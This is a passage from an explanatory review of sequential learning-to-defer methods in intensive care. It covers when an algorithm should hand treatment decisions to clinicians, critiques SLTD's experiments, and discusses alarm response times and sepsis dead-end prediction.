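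The decision to hand over depends a lot on the choice of $\tau$. Joshi and colleagues combined six thresholds from 0 to 1 with eleven costs from 0 to 10 and reported the best-performing pair. The best threshold for SLTD was 0.2 or 0.4 in every dataset, and either would lead to a handover in the worked case. This tuning is possible in a simulator, where a bad setting harms nobody. An ICU would have to choose $\tau$ before seeing the results, partly by judging how much risk is acceptable.

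Sonabend-W and colleagues apply a similar test with the clinician as the default. As their program learns a policy, it uses the sampled models to estimate the chance that a new treatment is no better than the clinician's in a given state. It adopts the new treatment only if that chance is below a set threshold of 1%, 5% or 10%. In the worked case, with the same handover cost, the chance is 50%, so the clinician would decide. On the sepsis records, the learned policy differed little from what clinicians did.

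They also use half of the sampled models to choose the new treatment and the other half to test it, so a treatment can't pass merely because it looked good in the models used to choose it. SLTD doesn't need this split to choose treatments because it evaluates a finished policy. But if developers trained the algorithm on the same records that SLTD uses, SLTD will tend to overestimate the algorithm's value.

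### Modelling uncertainty and chance

When SLTD hands over, it also gives the clinician an estimate of how uncertain the outcome is and why. It splits the variance of the final reward $r_T$ into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(r_T) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\text{Var}(r_T \mid \mu)\big]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_{\mu}\big(\mathbb{E}[r_T \mid \mu]\big)}_{\text{modelling uncertainty}},$$

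where $\mu$ is the sampled model of how the patient responds at the moment of handover. Chance is the variation that would remain even if that model were known to be correct. Modelling uncertainty is the disagreement between models about the average outcome, and more records could reduce it. The research literature calls these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

We apply the formula to the algorithm's decision in the worked case, using the value of the next state (90 or 60) as the outcome. If $p$ is the risk in one model, the variance within that model is $900\,p(1-p)$, which averages 129 over the ten models. The variance between the models' average outcomes is 15, so the total is 144. Modelling uncertainty is only about 10% of this total, but it can still determine the decision, because handing over is better under five of the models and worse under the other five.

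Joshi and colleagues apply the split to what happens after the clinician takes over. In the worked case, all ten models estimate the clinician's risk at 5%, so the system would report no modelling uncertainty. The clinician would not learn that the models' risk estimates for the algorithm differed, which is what made the decision close.

The formula also puts some doubt about the model in the wrong term. Its second term covers only uncertainty about the model at the moment of handover. Doubt about how the patient will respond at later steps goes into the first term, together with chance, even though more records could reduce that doubt. Joshi and colleagues also use a single estimate of the parameters that generate the sampled models, which leaves out any doubt about those parameters. In three sample runs from simulators, they found that modelling uncertainty made up 1% to 9% of the total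 variance, and they concluded that randomness in the patient's response was the main source of uncertainty. These low shares may partly reflect how they defined the split between the two terms.

They suggest that a clinician who sees high modelling uncertainty might consult colleagues or depart from usual practice, and that a patient whose outcome depends heavily on chance needs careful treatment. This advice could mislead the woman's doctor. If some recorded patients with her readings had weak hearts and others didn't, their different outcomes would look like chance, even though a heart scan could remove much of that uncertainty within minutes.

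*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticises this kind of two-way split more generally. It warns that common estimates of the two parts can be very inaccurate when data are limited, and recommends starting from the decision and the losses that could follow from it. For the worked case, that means asking how much better the choice would be if we knew which model was right. We would leave the decision to the algorithm in five models and hand over in the other five, for an average value of

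$$\frac{88.5 + 88.5 + 87 + 87 + 85.5 + 5 \times 85}{10} = 86.15.$$

The best choice without that knowledge is worth 85, so resolving the modelling uncertainty would add at most 1.15 points. This figure is more useful than the 10% share because the hospital can compare it directly with the cost of getting more information.

### A clinician whose choices are known in advance

To calculate the clinician's value, SLTD needs an estimate of the clinician's policy, meaning what the clinician would do in every state. It usually estimates this from past records, assuming that all the treatments came from a single policy. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be false and that nobody can test it. The calculation also assumes that the clinician who takes over will follow the estimated policy. Joshi and colleagues say that SLTD can handle some departures from it, but they leave large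 ones to future work.

A more serious error can arise when doctors know something that isn't in the records. In the earlier example, fluid helps patients in the early phase of septic shock and harms those in the late phase. Suppose doctors can recognise the phase at the bedside and always treat it correctly, but the phase isn't recorded. Overall survival is then 77 in 100.

In these records, 80 in 100 patients survived with fluid and 70 in 100 without it. A program that learns from them therefore predicts that 80 in 100 would survive under an algorithm that always gives fluid, compared with 77 under the doctors. The true figure for the algorithm is 74, because it would also give fluid to patients in the late phase. SLTD would leave the decision to the algorithm when it should hand over to a doctor. More records of the same kind would only bring the sampled models' predictions closer together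 around the wrong number. Liu and colleagues warn that learned models of patients can amplify bias from how doctors chose treatments.

Other methods assume less about the human expert. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026), for example, doesn't estimate the clinician's value. Its system abstains on some cases where good policies disagree, and each abstention is scored as a random choice between two treatments plus a fixed bonus. If 80% of patients survive with one treatment and 76% with the other, a random choice averages 78%. With a bonus of 3 percentage points, abstaining scores 81%, which beats the 80% from choosing the better treatment. But the bonus is the same whether doctors handle a problem well or badly. The method also covers only a single decision, so it can't compare abstaining now with abstaining later.

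In *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020) learn the human's policy while the system is running. They tested the method on simulated driving. Before each run, their program picks the switching plan that would work best under the most favourable assumptions that still fit the data. This learns efficiently in a simulator, but in an ICU it would mean testing optimistic guesses on patients.

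### The cost of one step

SLTD applies the same penalty $c$ to every step it hands over, whether the doctor is free or in the middle of a resuscitation. It also assumes the clinician takes over instantly. If the system signals at 20:00 but nobody acts until midnight, the patient gets the outcome of a midnight handover.

The length of a step also affects what $c$ means. A step lasts four hours in Pei and colleagues' sepsis system, while in Joshi and colleagues' experiments it lasts 15 minutes for diabetes and four to six months for HIV. Suppose having the clinician in charge for four hours adds 8 points of value. With four-hour steps and $c = 3.5$, the system hands over. If the same four hours are split into sixteen 15-minute steps, each adds only about 0.5 points, which is less than $c$, so the system waits every time and loses all 8 points.

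Dividing $c$ by sixteen, to about 0.22, would solve the problem if $c$ represented the time a clinician spends in charge, but not if it represented the cost of being interrupted, which doesn't depend on how often the algorithm makes decisions. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues use separate costs for the time a human spends in control and for each switch.

The equations above also don't deduct the cost of later handovers from $W$, although that cost, $c$, helps determine who acts at the next step. This makes waiting look slightly better than it is, because the algorithm's decision is more likely than the clinician's to lead to a state that needs a clinician. In the worked case, deducting $c$ would lower the value of the bad state from 60 to 56.5 and raise the average advantage of handing over now from 1 point to about 1.5.

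### Drift that follows the clock

SLTD can use different models for hour 4 and hour 20, but at each hour it uses the same ones for every patient. This suits changes that tend to happen on a schedule, such as the rise in insulin sensitivity over the first 18 hours of an ICU stay. It also requires patients to be in similar phases of illness at the same hour. A patient who arrives after two days of untreated sepsis may be in a later phase at hour 4 than another patient is at hour 20.

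The woman's heart weakened on no such schedule. Suppose 10% of patients with her readings at that hour have a weak heart, and that the algorithm's next dose gives them a 60% risk of the bad state, compared with 10% for everyone else. The average risk is

$$0.1 \times 60\% + 0.9 \times 10\% = 15\%.$$

A 15% risk is below the 16.7% at which handover becomes worthwhile in the worked case. With plenty of records, nearly all the sampled models will estimate the risk at close to 15%, and SLTD will leave the decision to the algorithm for all these patients. If the state included a heart scan, the system could distinguish patients with a weak heart from the others. The algorithm's value would be 72 for patients with a weak heart and 87 for the others. If the clinician's value after cost is still 85 for both groups, the system would hand over only the patients with a weak heart.

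The switching method of Montreuil and colleagues can respond to an unusual change in a single series, whereas SLTD's table stays the same during use. A developer could combine the two by making a running probability of change part of the patient's state, so that SLTD could hand over when that probability was high. The records would need to contain enough patients who had changed in a similar way, or the value estimates for those states would be unreliable.

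Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study a harder version of the problem in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. Their system has no contact with the expert during training, then must decide when to ask for help in unfamiliar conditions. They built a set of test tasks with simulated experts that could help researchers compare handover rules under unfamiliar changes. But the tasks can't supply the missing measurements that would reveal a change in a real patient.

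HIV records are better suited to SLTD in this respect. Joshi and colleagues include viral mutations, viral load and immune cell counts in the state, so the system can respond if one patient's virus becomes resistant earlier than usual. The equivalent for the woman would be a heart scan whose result is entered in her record before the 20:00 decision.

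## What have experiments with early handover shown?

Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD) hands over when it is likely enough that a clinician's decision now would be better than one more step under the algorithm. Joshi and colleagues tested it on a toy problem, a diabetes simulator and the records of people with HIV, but not on ICU data. In the toy problem and the simulator, they could run each handover rule and observe the results. With the HIV records, they could only estimate the results, because no doctor had treated patients under the rule.

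### A toy problem in which the better action flips

The toy problem has eight states, 0 to 7, and two actions. Every run starts in state 0, lasts 15 steps and moves towards state 7. The reward is +1 per step, except in state 6, where it is −5. At first, one action makes state 6 less likely and the other makes it more likely. Between steps 5 and 12 these effects swap, and the risk of state 6 keeps growing. In states 2, 3 and 4, the algorithm's policy favours the harmful action both before and after the swap.

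This design favors early handover. States 2 to 4 still earn +1, so the algorithm's mistakes look harmless until the run reaches state 6. When Joshi and colleagues set the handover cost to zero, SLTD handed over in states 2 to 4, before the loss. A version that considered only the next reward handed over in state 6, after the loss.

### One virtual patient becomes another

The second test used an open-source version of an FDA-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes. Each run simulated 24 hours for a virtual adolescent, with a choice of 25 treatment combinations every 15 minutes. The reward depended on how much the danger from high or low glucose had changed since the previous reading.

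Joshi and colleagues picked two virtual patients for each run and gradually replaced the first one's characteristics, such as insulin sensitivity, with the second one's. After $t$ minutes, the first patient's share of the mixture is

$$w(t) = 0.5 + 0.5\cos(0.0025\,t).$$

The share is 81% after six hours, 50% after ten and a half, and zero after about 21 hours. The algorithm learned its policy from patients who did not change. The "clinician" is a second program that learned from patients who did, and it sometimes chooses a treatment at random.

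### When to change HIV drugs

For the HIV studies, Joshi and colleagues used the records of 32,960 patients from the EuResist database. The records cover an average of 14 years, divided into steps of four to six months. The possible actions are the 25 most common drug combinations. HIV mutates during treatment and can become resistant, so drugs that worked for years may stop working.

In the first study, the algorithm's policy is a first-line therapy and the clinician's is the second-line therapy that guidelines recommend when resistance develops. A handover here means a change of drugs, so the study doesn't test whether a doctor can take over a case. In the second study, the algorithm's policy is a first-line therapy for HIV subtype C, and the clinician's is a therapy that medical collaborators chose for "subtype M". Virologists normally use M for the larger group that includes subtype C,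 so it is unclear which patients this study represents.

### How a mixture can beat both parties

The table shows the average total reward with SLTD, with the clinician making every decision, and with the algorithm making every decision. The ± figures are two standard errors. Rewards are on a different scale in each test, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Test | SLTD | Steps handed over | Clinician alone | Algorithm alone |
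|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 8.03 ± 0.04 | 51% | 5.49 ± 0.04 | −1.80 ± 0.07 |
| Diabetes | 36.9 ± 0.2 | 40% | 34.2 ± 0.2 | 13.2 ± 0.2 |
| HIV I | 14.8 ± 0.3 | 34% | 14.1 ± 0.6 | 5.8 ± 0.2 |
| HIV II | 8.8 ± 0.1 | 46% | 5.6 ± 0.2 | 3.3 ± 0.3 |

SLTD can beat the clinician because the algorithm does better in some states and the clinician does better in others. Suppose half of all decisions concern stable patients, for whom the algorithm scores 10 points and the clinician 8. The other half concern patients who have changed, for whom the algorithm scores 0 and the clinician 6. The algorithm alone averages 5 and the clinician alone averages 7, but a rule that gives each decision to whichever does better averages 8.

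In the toy problem, each step in state 6 scores six points less than a step in any other state, so SLTD's lead of 2.54 points over the clinician means about 0.4 fewer steps in state 6 per run. In the diabetes test, part of the lead may come from the clinician's random treatments, since the algorithm can avoid those errors whenever it makes the decision. A more consistent simulated clinician would leave less room for improvement. Most of SLTD's gain over the algorithm alone comes from having this clinician available, since the clinician alone scores 21 points more than the algorithm and SLTD adds fewer than three to that.

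The lead over the clinician in HIV I is not convincing. The two ranges, 14.5 to 15.1 and 13.5 to 14.7, overlap. A more direct test looks at the difference itself, which is 0.67 with a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{0.13^2 + 0.30^2} \approx 0.32.$$

That makes the lead just over two standard errors, which is borderline even if the margins are accurate, and they may be too narrow. In the toy problem, a version of SLTD that handed over at every step scored 5.59 ± 0.05, while the clinician alone scored 5.49 ± 0.04. Both gave the same treatment, so the ranges should overlap, but they don't. A discrepancy of 0.1 hardly matters beside a lead of 2.54, but a similar problem with the margins could easily remove the lead in HIV I. HIV I does suggest that SLTD could match the clinician's policy while using it for only a third of the steps.

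### What each part of the method contributes

Joshi and colleagues also removed parts of SLTD one at a time and compared the full method with other ways of deferring. Each cell shows the average reward, with the share of steps handed over in brackets.

| Method | Toy problem | Diabetes | HIV I | HIV II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SLTD | 8.03 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |
| Fixed dynamics | 5.59 (100%) | 34.3 (100%) | 11.0 (63%) | 4.3 (32%) |
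| Next reward only | 5.58 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
| One sampled model | 8.01 (51%) | 36.7 (30%) | 9.3 (52%) | 6.5 (37%) |
| Madras's one-off method | 5.73 (100%) | 35.4 (33%) | 3.3 (40%) | 5.0 (36%) |
| Mozannar and Sontag's one-off method | 6.37 (47%) | −15.2 (1%) | 3.8 (29%) | 4.7 (42%) |
| Permanent handover | 3.04 (51%) | 13.3 (0%) | – | – |

The fixed-dynamics version assumes that a treatment has the same effects throughout the run. In the toy problem, it averages an action's effects over the periods when the action helps and when it harms, so it can't identify when it is safe to leave the algorithm in charge. In both the toy problem and the diabetes test, it did best by handing over every time. These results support the claim that modelling change over time can save clinicians' time as well as improve outcomes.

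That benefit depends on how much the dynamics change. In an earlier toy problem from their 2021 preprint, Joshi and colleagues made the outcomes increasingly random but did not swap the effects of the two actions. The fixed-dynamics version scored slightly higher than SLTD, 5.94 against 5.85. With this milder drift, fitting a single model to more data helped more than fitting a separate model for each step.

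The toy problem strongly supports looking beyond the next reward, but the diabetes test, the only one with a realistic simulated patient, gives no evidence that handing over early for the sake of later outcomes did any good. In that test, the next-reward version scored 36.8, with a margin of error that easily includes SLTD's 36.9, and handed over about as often. Joshi and colleagues explain that treatment effects show up quickly in this simulator, so the next reward is already a good guide. Looking ahead appears to help a great deal in both HIV studies, but those values are estimates.

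The version with one sampled model ignores uncertainty about how patients respond. It did almost as well as full SLTD in the toy problem and the diabetes test, and handed over less often in the diabetes test. It did much worse in the HIV studies, where Joshi and colleagues believe the data were too sparse to identify the right model. However, the sampled model is picked at random from the plausible ones and may be a poor one. A fairer comparison would use the average of all the plausible models. Without it, we can't tell how much of full SLTD's advantage comes from accounting for uncertainty and how much from avoiding an unlucky draw.

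The one-off methods treat each decision separately, like the X-ray program. Joshi and colleagues adapted the method of Madras and colleagues to use the same algorithm's policy as SLTD, so it is the better comparison. It came within 1.5 points of SLTD in the diabetes test. Mozannar and Sontag's method learns its own treatments, so its score of −15.2 reflects poor dosing as well as poor handover. In the toy test, SLTD's score falls within that method's margin of ±2.2. In HIV I, both one-off methods scored lower than the algorithm alone, despite handing over at least 29% of the steps. Combining an algorithm with a clinician can therefore give worse results than either alone if the handovers come at the wrong times.

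Permanent handover did poorly, but this is weak evidence on whether clinicians should keep a case once they have it, because the permanent version, unlike SLTD, had no estimate of what the clinician would do after taking over. In the toy problem, it handed over the same share of steps as SLTD and scored five points lower, so the share of steps handed over doesn't by itself explain SLTD's success.

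### The sepsis simulator

The test closest to intensive care appears only in the 2021 preprint. It used a simulator of patients with sepsis and diabetes, who have one of 720 combinations of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose levels and receive antibiotics, vasopressors or ventilation. Joshi and colleagues made these measurements fluctuate more as each ten-step run went on. They also made the algorithm choose treatments at random from step 3.

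SLTD scored −0.34, compared with −0.39 for the next-reward version and −0.83 for the algorithm alone. Again, considering only the next reward gave most of the improvement. The fixed-dynamics version scored −1.46, so deferring with the wrong model was worse than never deferring. The simulation is an easy test of timing, because the algorithm fails at the same step in every run. It also differs from the woman's case, in which the algorithm went out of date but did not start acting at random.

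The preprint also contains the most direct experiment on delay. Joshi and colleagues let SLTD choose the time of the first handover, then postponed it by different amounts. In the toy problem, every delay made the total reward more variable. They did not report how the delays changed the average reward, so the experiment does not show how much worse outcomes became.

### Simulated clinicians and tuned settings

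In all of these experiments, programs or standard drug regimens stood in for clinicians and were always available. In the 2021 preprint, Joshi and colleagues made the simulated diabetes clinician choose more randomly as the day went on. Real clinicians' performance also changes during the day. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a deferral method that tracks an expert's recent accuracy, but they also tested it with simulated experts, on one-off decisions such as reading chest X-rays.

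SLTD also returns control to the algorithm whenever the rule favours it. The diabetes test has 96 steps a day, so at a handover rate of 40% the clinician makes about 38 decisions and is in charge for about nine and a half hours. Joshi and colleagues don't report how often control switched, so the clinician could have had one long handover or 38 separate interruptions, which are very different workloads.

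Joshi and colleagues chose settings in a way that favoured handing over. They reported each method's best-performing settings, but the reported values don't subtract the penalty for handovers, so a method loses nothing by calling the clinician at every step. SLTD performed best with a penalty of only 0.01 in the toy problem and the diabetes test, so these results assume that using the clinician's time has almost no downside. Montreuil and colleagues used a safer procedure for their weather forecasts, choosing the competing methods' settings on one period of data and comparing performance on a later one.

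One of the reported settings is also puzzling. In the fixed-dynamics version of the toy problem, the algorithm handed over at every step despite a handover cost of 5, nearly as much as the six points lost by a step in state 6. It did so even in states where one decision could hardly make a five-point difference. The code may apply the cost differently from the published rule, which an independent replication could check.

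### How the HIV values were estimated

To score a handover rule on the HIV data, Joshi and colleagues fitted a model of how patients respond to treatment and ran the rule on 1,000 simulated patients. They acknowledge that the results may be biased if the model is biased. The ± figures don't account for this possible bias, and simulating a million patients would make them much smaller without adding any evidence about real patients.

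The comparison may also favour SLTD. Its handover rule and the simulated patients both come from models fitted to HIV records, and Joshi and colleagues don't mention testing on a separate group of patients. If doctors tended to give second-line therapy to patients who took their pills reliably, and the records don't show who did, both models would attribute some of the benefit of reliable pill-taking to the drugs themselves. SLTD would then appear to gain by switching to those drugs. The one-off methods don't use a model of how patients change, so they would benefit less from this shared error. Liu and colleagues say that policies developed with learned models of patients need prospective validation, which SLTD has not had.

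The HIV handovers at least came at medically sensible times. SLTD was more likely to hand over when the virus had become resistant or treatment was no longer controlling it. But doctors already change drugs at those points, and the harm may be visible by then. To show a benefit from early handover, a study would need to find that SLTD recommended the change before treatment failed and that patients who changed then did better.

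### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of SLTD or a study of sequential handover timing in ICU patients. Even studies of one-off deferral have rarely involved real clinicians. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes itself as the first test of learning to defer on medical data with real human annotations, and it covers image reading.

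Some related work does use ICU records. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) evaluates treatment policies for patients with repeated low blood pressure during their first 72 hours in a Boston ICU. The policies choose between 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The paper estimates the policies' value from past records but doesn't test when to hand over. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) provides a public simulation of sepsis treatment built from real records. Researchers could use it to compare handover rules, but they would first have to add changes in how patients respond to treatment.

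The closest later experiment uses games and simulated machines. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) trained a program to imitate an expert from 30 demonstrations, along with rival policies that fit the same demonstrations. While the program runs, it compares its choices with theirs and hands over for the rest of the run once the choices differ too much. Such disagreement suggests that the demonstrations no longer determine what the expert would do.

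Goel and colleagues then changed the dynamics, for example by making a pendulum 40% heavier or cutting a walking robot's motor torque to 40% of normal. They measured how much of the gap between the program and the expert the handovers closed:

$$\frac{\text{score with handover} - \text{program's score alone}}{\text{expert's score} - \text{program's score alone}}.$$

The result was 99.8% for the pendulum, 51% for the robot and 61% to 98% for three Atari games. When the dynamics had not changed, the program handed over in only 1.6% to 6.2% of runs. A simpler rule based on the share of rival policies that disagreed did about as well in every task except the pendulum.

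The method worked poorly when the changed environment still resembled the one in training. Handovers closed only 11% to 14% of the robot's gap when the loss of torque was milder or when there was wind. They closed none of it after a single shove at the start of a run, because the later states resembled those in training. The woman's algorithm would have the same problem at 20:00.

In one version of the game Space Invaders, handing over late gave a worse score than never handing over. This is direct evidence that a handover can come too late to help, though only in a video game. The expert was also a program, which could take over instantly and without penalty, whereas the woman's doctor would have to reach her bed and work out what had changed.

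## How much warning does the clinician need, and what do false handovers cost?

A handover signal has to come early enough for a clinician to reach the patient, understand the case and start treatment before the harm is permanent. But a system that signals earlier is usually wrong more often, and every false handover takes up the time of the same few doctors.

### Counting back from irreversible harm

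Suppose a patient's condition changes at 14:00 and the harm becomes irreversible at 15:30. The right treatment takes 15 minutes to work, so it must start by 15:15. The clinician needs 15 minutes to understand the case, so must be at the bedside by 15:00, which is the last safe handover point. If the clinician takes another 15 minutes to arrive, the system must send the signal by 14:45. That leaves it 45 minutes to detect the change.

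With a reading every five minutes, the CUSUM monitor described earlier needs about 42 minutes to detect a moderate shift. The total is

$$42 + 15 + 15 + 15 = 87 \text{ minutes},$$

three fewer than the 90 available. With hourly readings, the same monitor would need more than eight hours, so the patient would be past saving long before the signal.

The three-minute margin is also less safe than it looks, because 42 minutes is an average. If the total time varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, treatment comes too late for about 44% of patients. To treat 95% of them in time, the average total would have to fall to about 57 minutes, which would leave the system only 12 minutes, or two or three readings, to detect the change.

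### How quickly staff respond

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) measured one of these delays, the time it takes for somebody to come. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after an alarm that might be critical. In the ICU, the median was 3.3 minutes when no clinician was already in the room. A quarter of the responses took more than 14.4 minutes, so allowing 15 minutes would have covered only about three quarters of the alarms.

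Nurses responded more slowly when the same patient's monitor had recently produced many alarms that needed no action:

| Such alarms in the previous two hours | Median response | Alarms timed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 70 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 122 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 27 |

Alarm fatigue could explain this pattern, but the study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how sick the patients were, and all the filming took place on weekdays between 9:00 and 18:00. A later video study by Bonafide's team suggests that workload and tiredness also matter. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, while those with more than one took 10.6 minutes. Response times rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would double them in about five hours.

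For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues recorded ten infants in a Dutch neonatal ICU for nearly 2,400 hours. (This is a different Joshi from the developer of SLTD.) When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of critical alarms. This may not have been neglect, because the nurses carried devices that displayed the alarms and used what they knew about the infant to decide whether to go. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, whereas a patient whose treatment no longer works is much less likely to recover before anyone arrives.

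All three video studies timed nurses caring for children. Changing treatment in septic shock would usually require a doctor as well, and the nurse might have to call one. The studies also provide no evidence for the other two 15-minute allowances, one for understanding the case and one for the treatment to work. A hospital could use unannounced drills to measure how long it takes to understand a case, but the time a treatment needs to work depends on the treatment.

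### When the system has to predict

A system can afford to wait for a change and then react only if

$$d_{\text{detect}} + d_{\text{reach}} + d_{\text{understand}} + d_{\text{act}} < H,$$

where each $d$ is one of the four delays and $H$ is the time between the change and irreversible harm. In the example, the last three delays add up to 45 minutes. If the harm became irreversible after 40 minutes instead of 90, even instant detection would be too late, so the system would have to predict the change before it happened. It would also have to predict if a detector could meet the deadline only by producing more false alarms than the staff could handle.

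Many emergencies in intensive care build up slowly enough to predict. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (Gim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which 77% to 90% of ICU cardiac arrests started with a heart rhythm that an electric shock can't correct, which suggests gradual decline. Expert panels that reviewed such arrests found something potentially preventable in more than half, most often a delayed response to the patient's deterioration.

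Gim and colleagues tested iCARS, a program that Korean regulators have approved for predicting cardiac arrest in the ICU. They used the records of 30,487 admissions to a hospital not involved in its development. They compared it with NEWS2, a standard bedside score, at a threshold where iCARS produced no more alarms than NEWS2. iCARS detected a larger share of the moments in the last 12 hours before an arrest, by 37 percentage points. Limiting the alarms this way makes the test fairer than comparing accuracy alone, because almost any score can give more warning by triggering more alarms.

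The median warning was 11.4 hours, close to the 12-hour maximum the analysis could count. But in 54% of admissions with an arrest, the score was already above the threshold when those 12 hours began, having first crossed it a median of 72 hours before the arrest. A warning three days ahead identifies a patient the staff probably already know is very sick. It does little to help them decide whether a doctor should take over dosing at 16:00 or 20:00.

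There are other reasons for caution. Two of the five researchers work for the manufacturer, and the study assigned no treatment. About three quarters of the events were deaths without attempted resuscitation, and the records don't show which of them followed a decision to withdraw treatment. For arrests in which staff did attempt resuscitation, the program's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.87. (The AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

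### Medical dead-ends

Counting back from irreversible harm requires knowing when the harm becomes irreversible. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, tried to find this point in patient records. They define a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. In practice, their program can only flag states where death looks likely. The last safe handover point must leave the clinician enough time to act before the patient enters a dead-end.

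Their method uses two value functions. The first gives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. If $Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the value of giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best treatments afterwards, then

$$-Q_D^*(s,a) = p_{\text{end}} + p_{\text{now}} + p_{\text{later}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{end}}$ is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end, $p_{\text{now}}$ is the probability that the patient dies immediately, and $p_{\text{later}}$ is the probability of a later death despite the best possible care. The sum is the lowest achievable risk of death after that treatment. In a dead-end, this risk is 100% for every treatment.

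The second function gives +1 for recovery, so its value $Q_R^*$ is the highest achievable chance of recovery. With perfect knowledge, the risk of death given by the first function and the chance of recovery given by the second would add up to 100%. Fatemi and colleagues estimate the two separately with neural networks and use the second as a check on the first.

They also derive a limit on how often a policy may choose each treatment:

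$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a).$$

If a dose would leave the patient with an 80% risk of death even with the best later treatment, the policy should choose that dose at most 20% of the time. This limit restricts dangerous treatments without having to identify the best one, which is harder to do from old records.

### What the sepsis records showed

Fatemi and colleagues trained the networks on four-hour steps from MIMIC-III and tested them on 2,942 other patients with sepsis, 282 of whom died. The program raised a red flag when the median estimated risk of death across 25 treatments was at least 25% and the median estimated chance of recovery was at most 75%. They used the median because the best-looking treatment's score may result from an estimation error.

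A red flag is a much weaker finding than a dead-end, because the threshold is far from certain death and a patient can have a high median risk even if a few of the 25 treatments would work. This may be an advantage for handover, since a clinician could still help such a patient.

Red flags lasted more than eight hours for 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of survivors. Earlier flags were less reliable. The program identified 2.7% of the patients who died as in a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If those rates apply to the whole test group, the program identified about eight patients who died and about five who survived, and so can't have been in a dead-end.

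The flags also came late. Among 151 patients with long enough records, the estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, and doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply at the same time. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the decline, because the networks rated other treatments as safer. It seems at least as likely that doctors raised the doses because the patients were getting worse.

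*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) presents DistDeD, a more cautious version of the original dead-end method. DistDeD estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each treatment and judges the treatment by the average of its worst outcomes. It also penalizes rarely used treatments, as conservative Q-learning does. In hourly records of 6,188 patients with sepsis, DistDeD gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average than the original method.

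Part of that gain may come simply from a more sensitive alarm. The only outcomes are death and survival, so an exact distribution contains no information beyond the probability of death $p$. The average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes is then

$$-\min(1,\; p/\alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 10\%$, a 4% risk of death counts as 40%, and any risk of 10% or more counts as certain death. Warnings also came earlier, by a similar margin, for patients who survived.

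DistDeD was better than the original method at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.66. A more sensitive alarm can't explain this difference. But adding only the conservative penalty to the original method raised its AUROC to 0.77, so most of the improvement didn't require modelling the distribution.

Dead-end methods can cover other kinds of permanent harm too. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) describes a system for managing antibiotics and similar drugs that can injure the kidneys. It predicts eight outcomes, including death and dialysis, and warns when a patient's risk passes a safety threshold. Its AUROC was 0.92 for dialysis and 0.85 for death in the ICU. These are good predictive results, but they don't establish that a doctor who acted on the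 warning could have saved the kidneys.

### The records show only what doctors tried

A state can look like a dead end because nobody in the records gave the treatment that would have worked. For example, if 50 past patients in the same state as the man with the bleeding ulcer all received fluid and norepinephrine, and 45 died, the program will estimate a risk of death of about 90%. Blood and a procedure to stop the bleeding might have saved 40 of the 50, but neither is among the program's 25 treatments. If staff took the flag literally, they would give up on a patient whom a clinician could still save.

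The networks can also miss a real dead-end if they value a treatment too highly, because they assign a value to every treatment, including ones that no doctor gave in that state. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks probably extrapolate in this way, although the median reduces the effect.

Another problem is that the last record of a patient whose death is imminent counts as a death, even though it may be the moment when staff disconnect life support or the patient asks to stop treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment because they think a state is hopeless, every such patient dies and the program classifies the state as hopeless. Doctors who trusted the flag would then withdraw treatment from more patients in that state, adding more deaths to the data.

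Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags alone to deny treatment, and they did not test the program on another hospital's data. Killian and colleagues do not claim that the treatments caused the outcomes. Given these limits, I trust the flags more as a reason to examine a patient than as an estimate of the time left.

A handover signal that compares treatments within one patient state would be more useful. If the algorithm recommends a dose with an estimated 60% risk of death while several common alternatives have a 30% risk, a clinician may still be able to change the outcome. Fatemi and colleagues did not test this comparison as a handover signal, though their networks already produce the estimates it needs.

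### What it costs to change hands

A system that reconsiders every hour who should decide can pass a patient back and forth when the algorithm and the clinician perform about equally well. Each time, someone has to interrupt other work and learn the case again. SLTD adds the same cost $c$ for every decision the clinician makes, so it doesn't specifically discourage switching.

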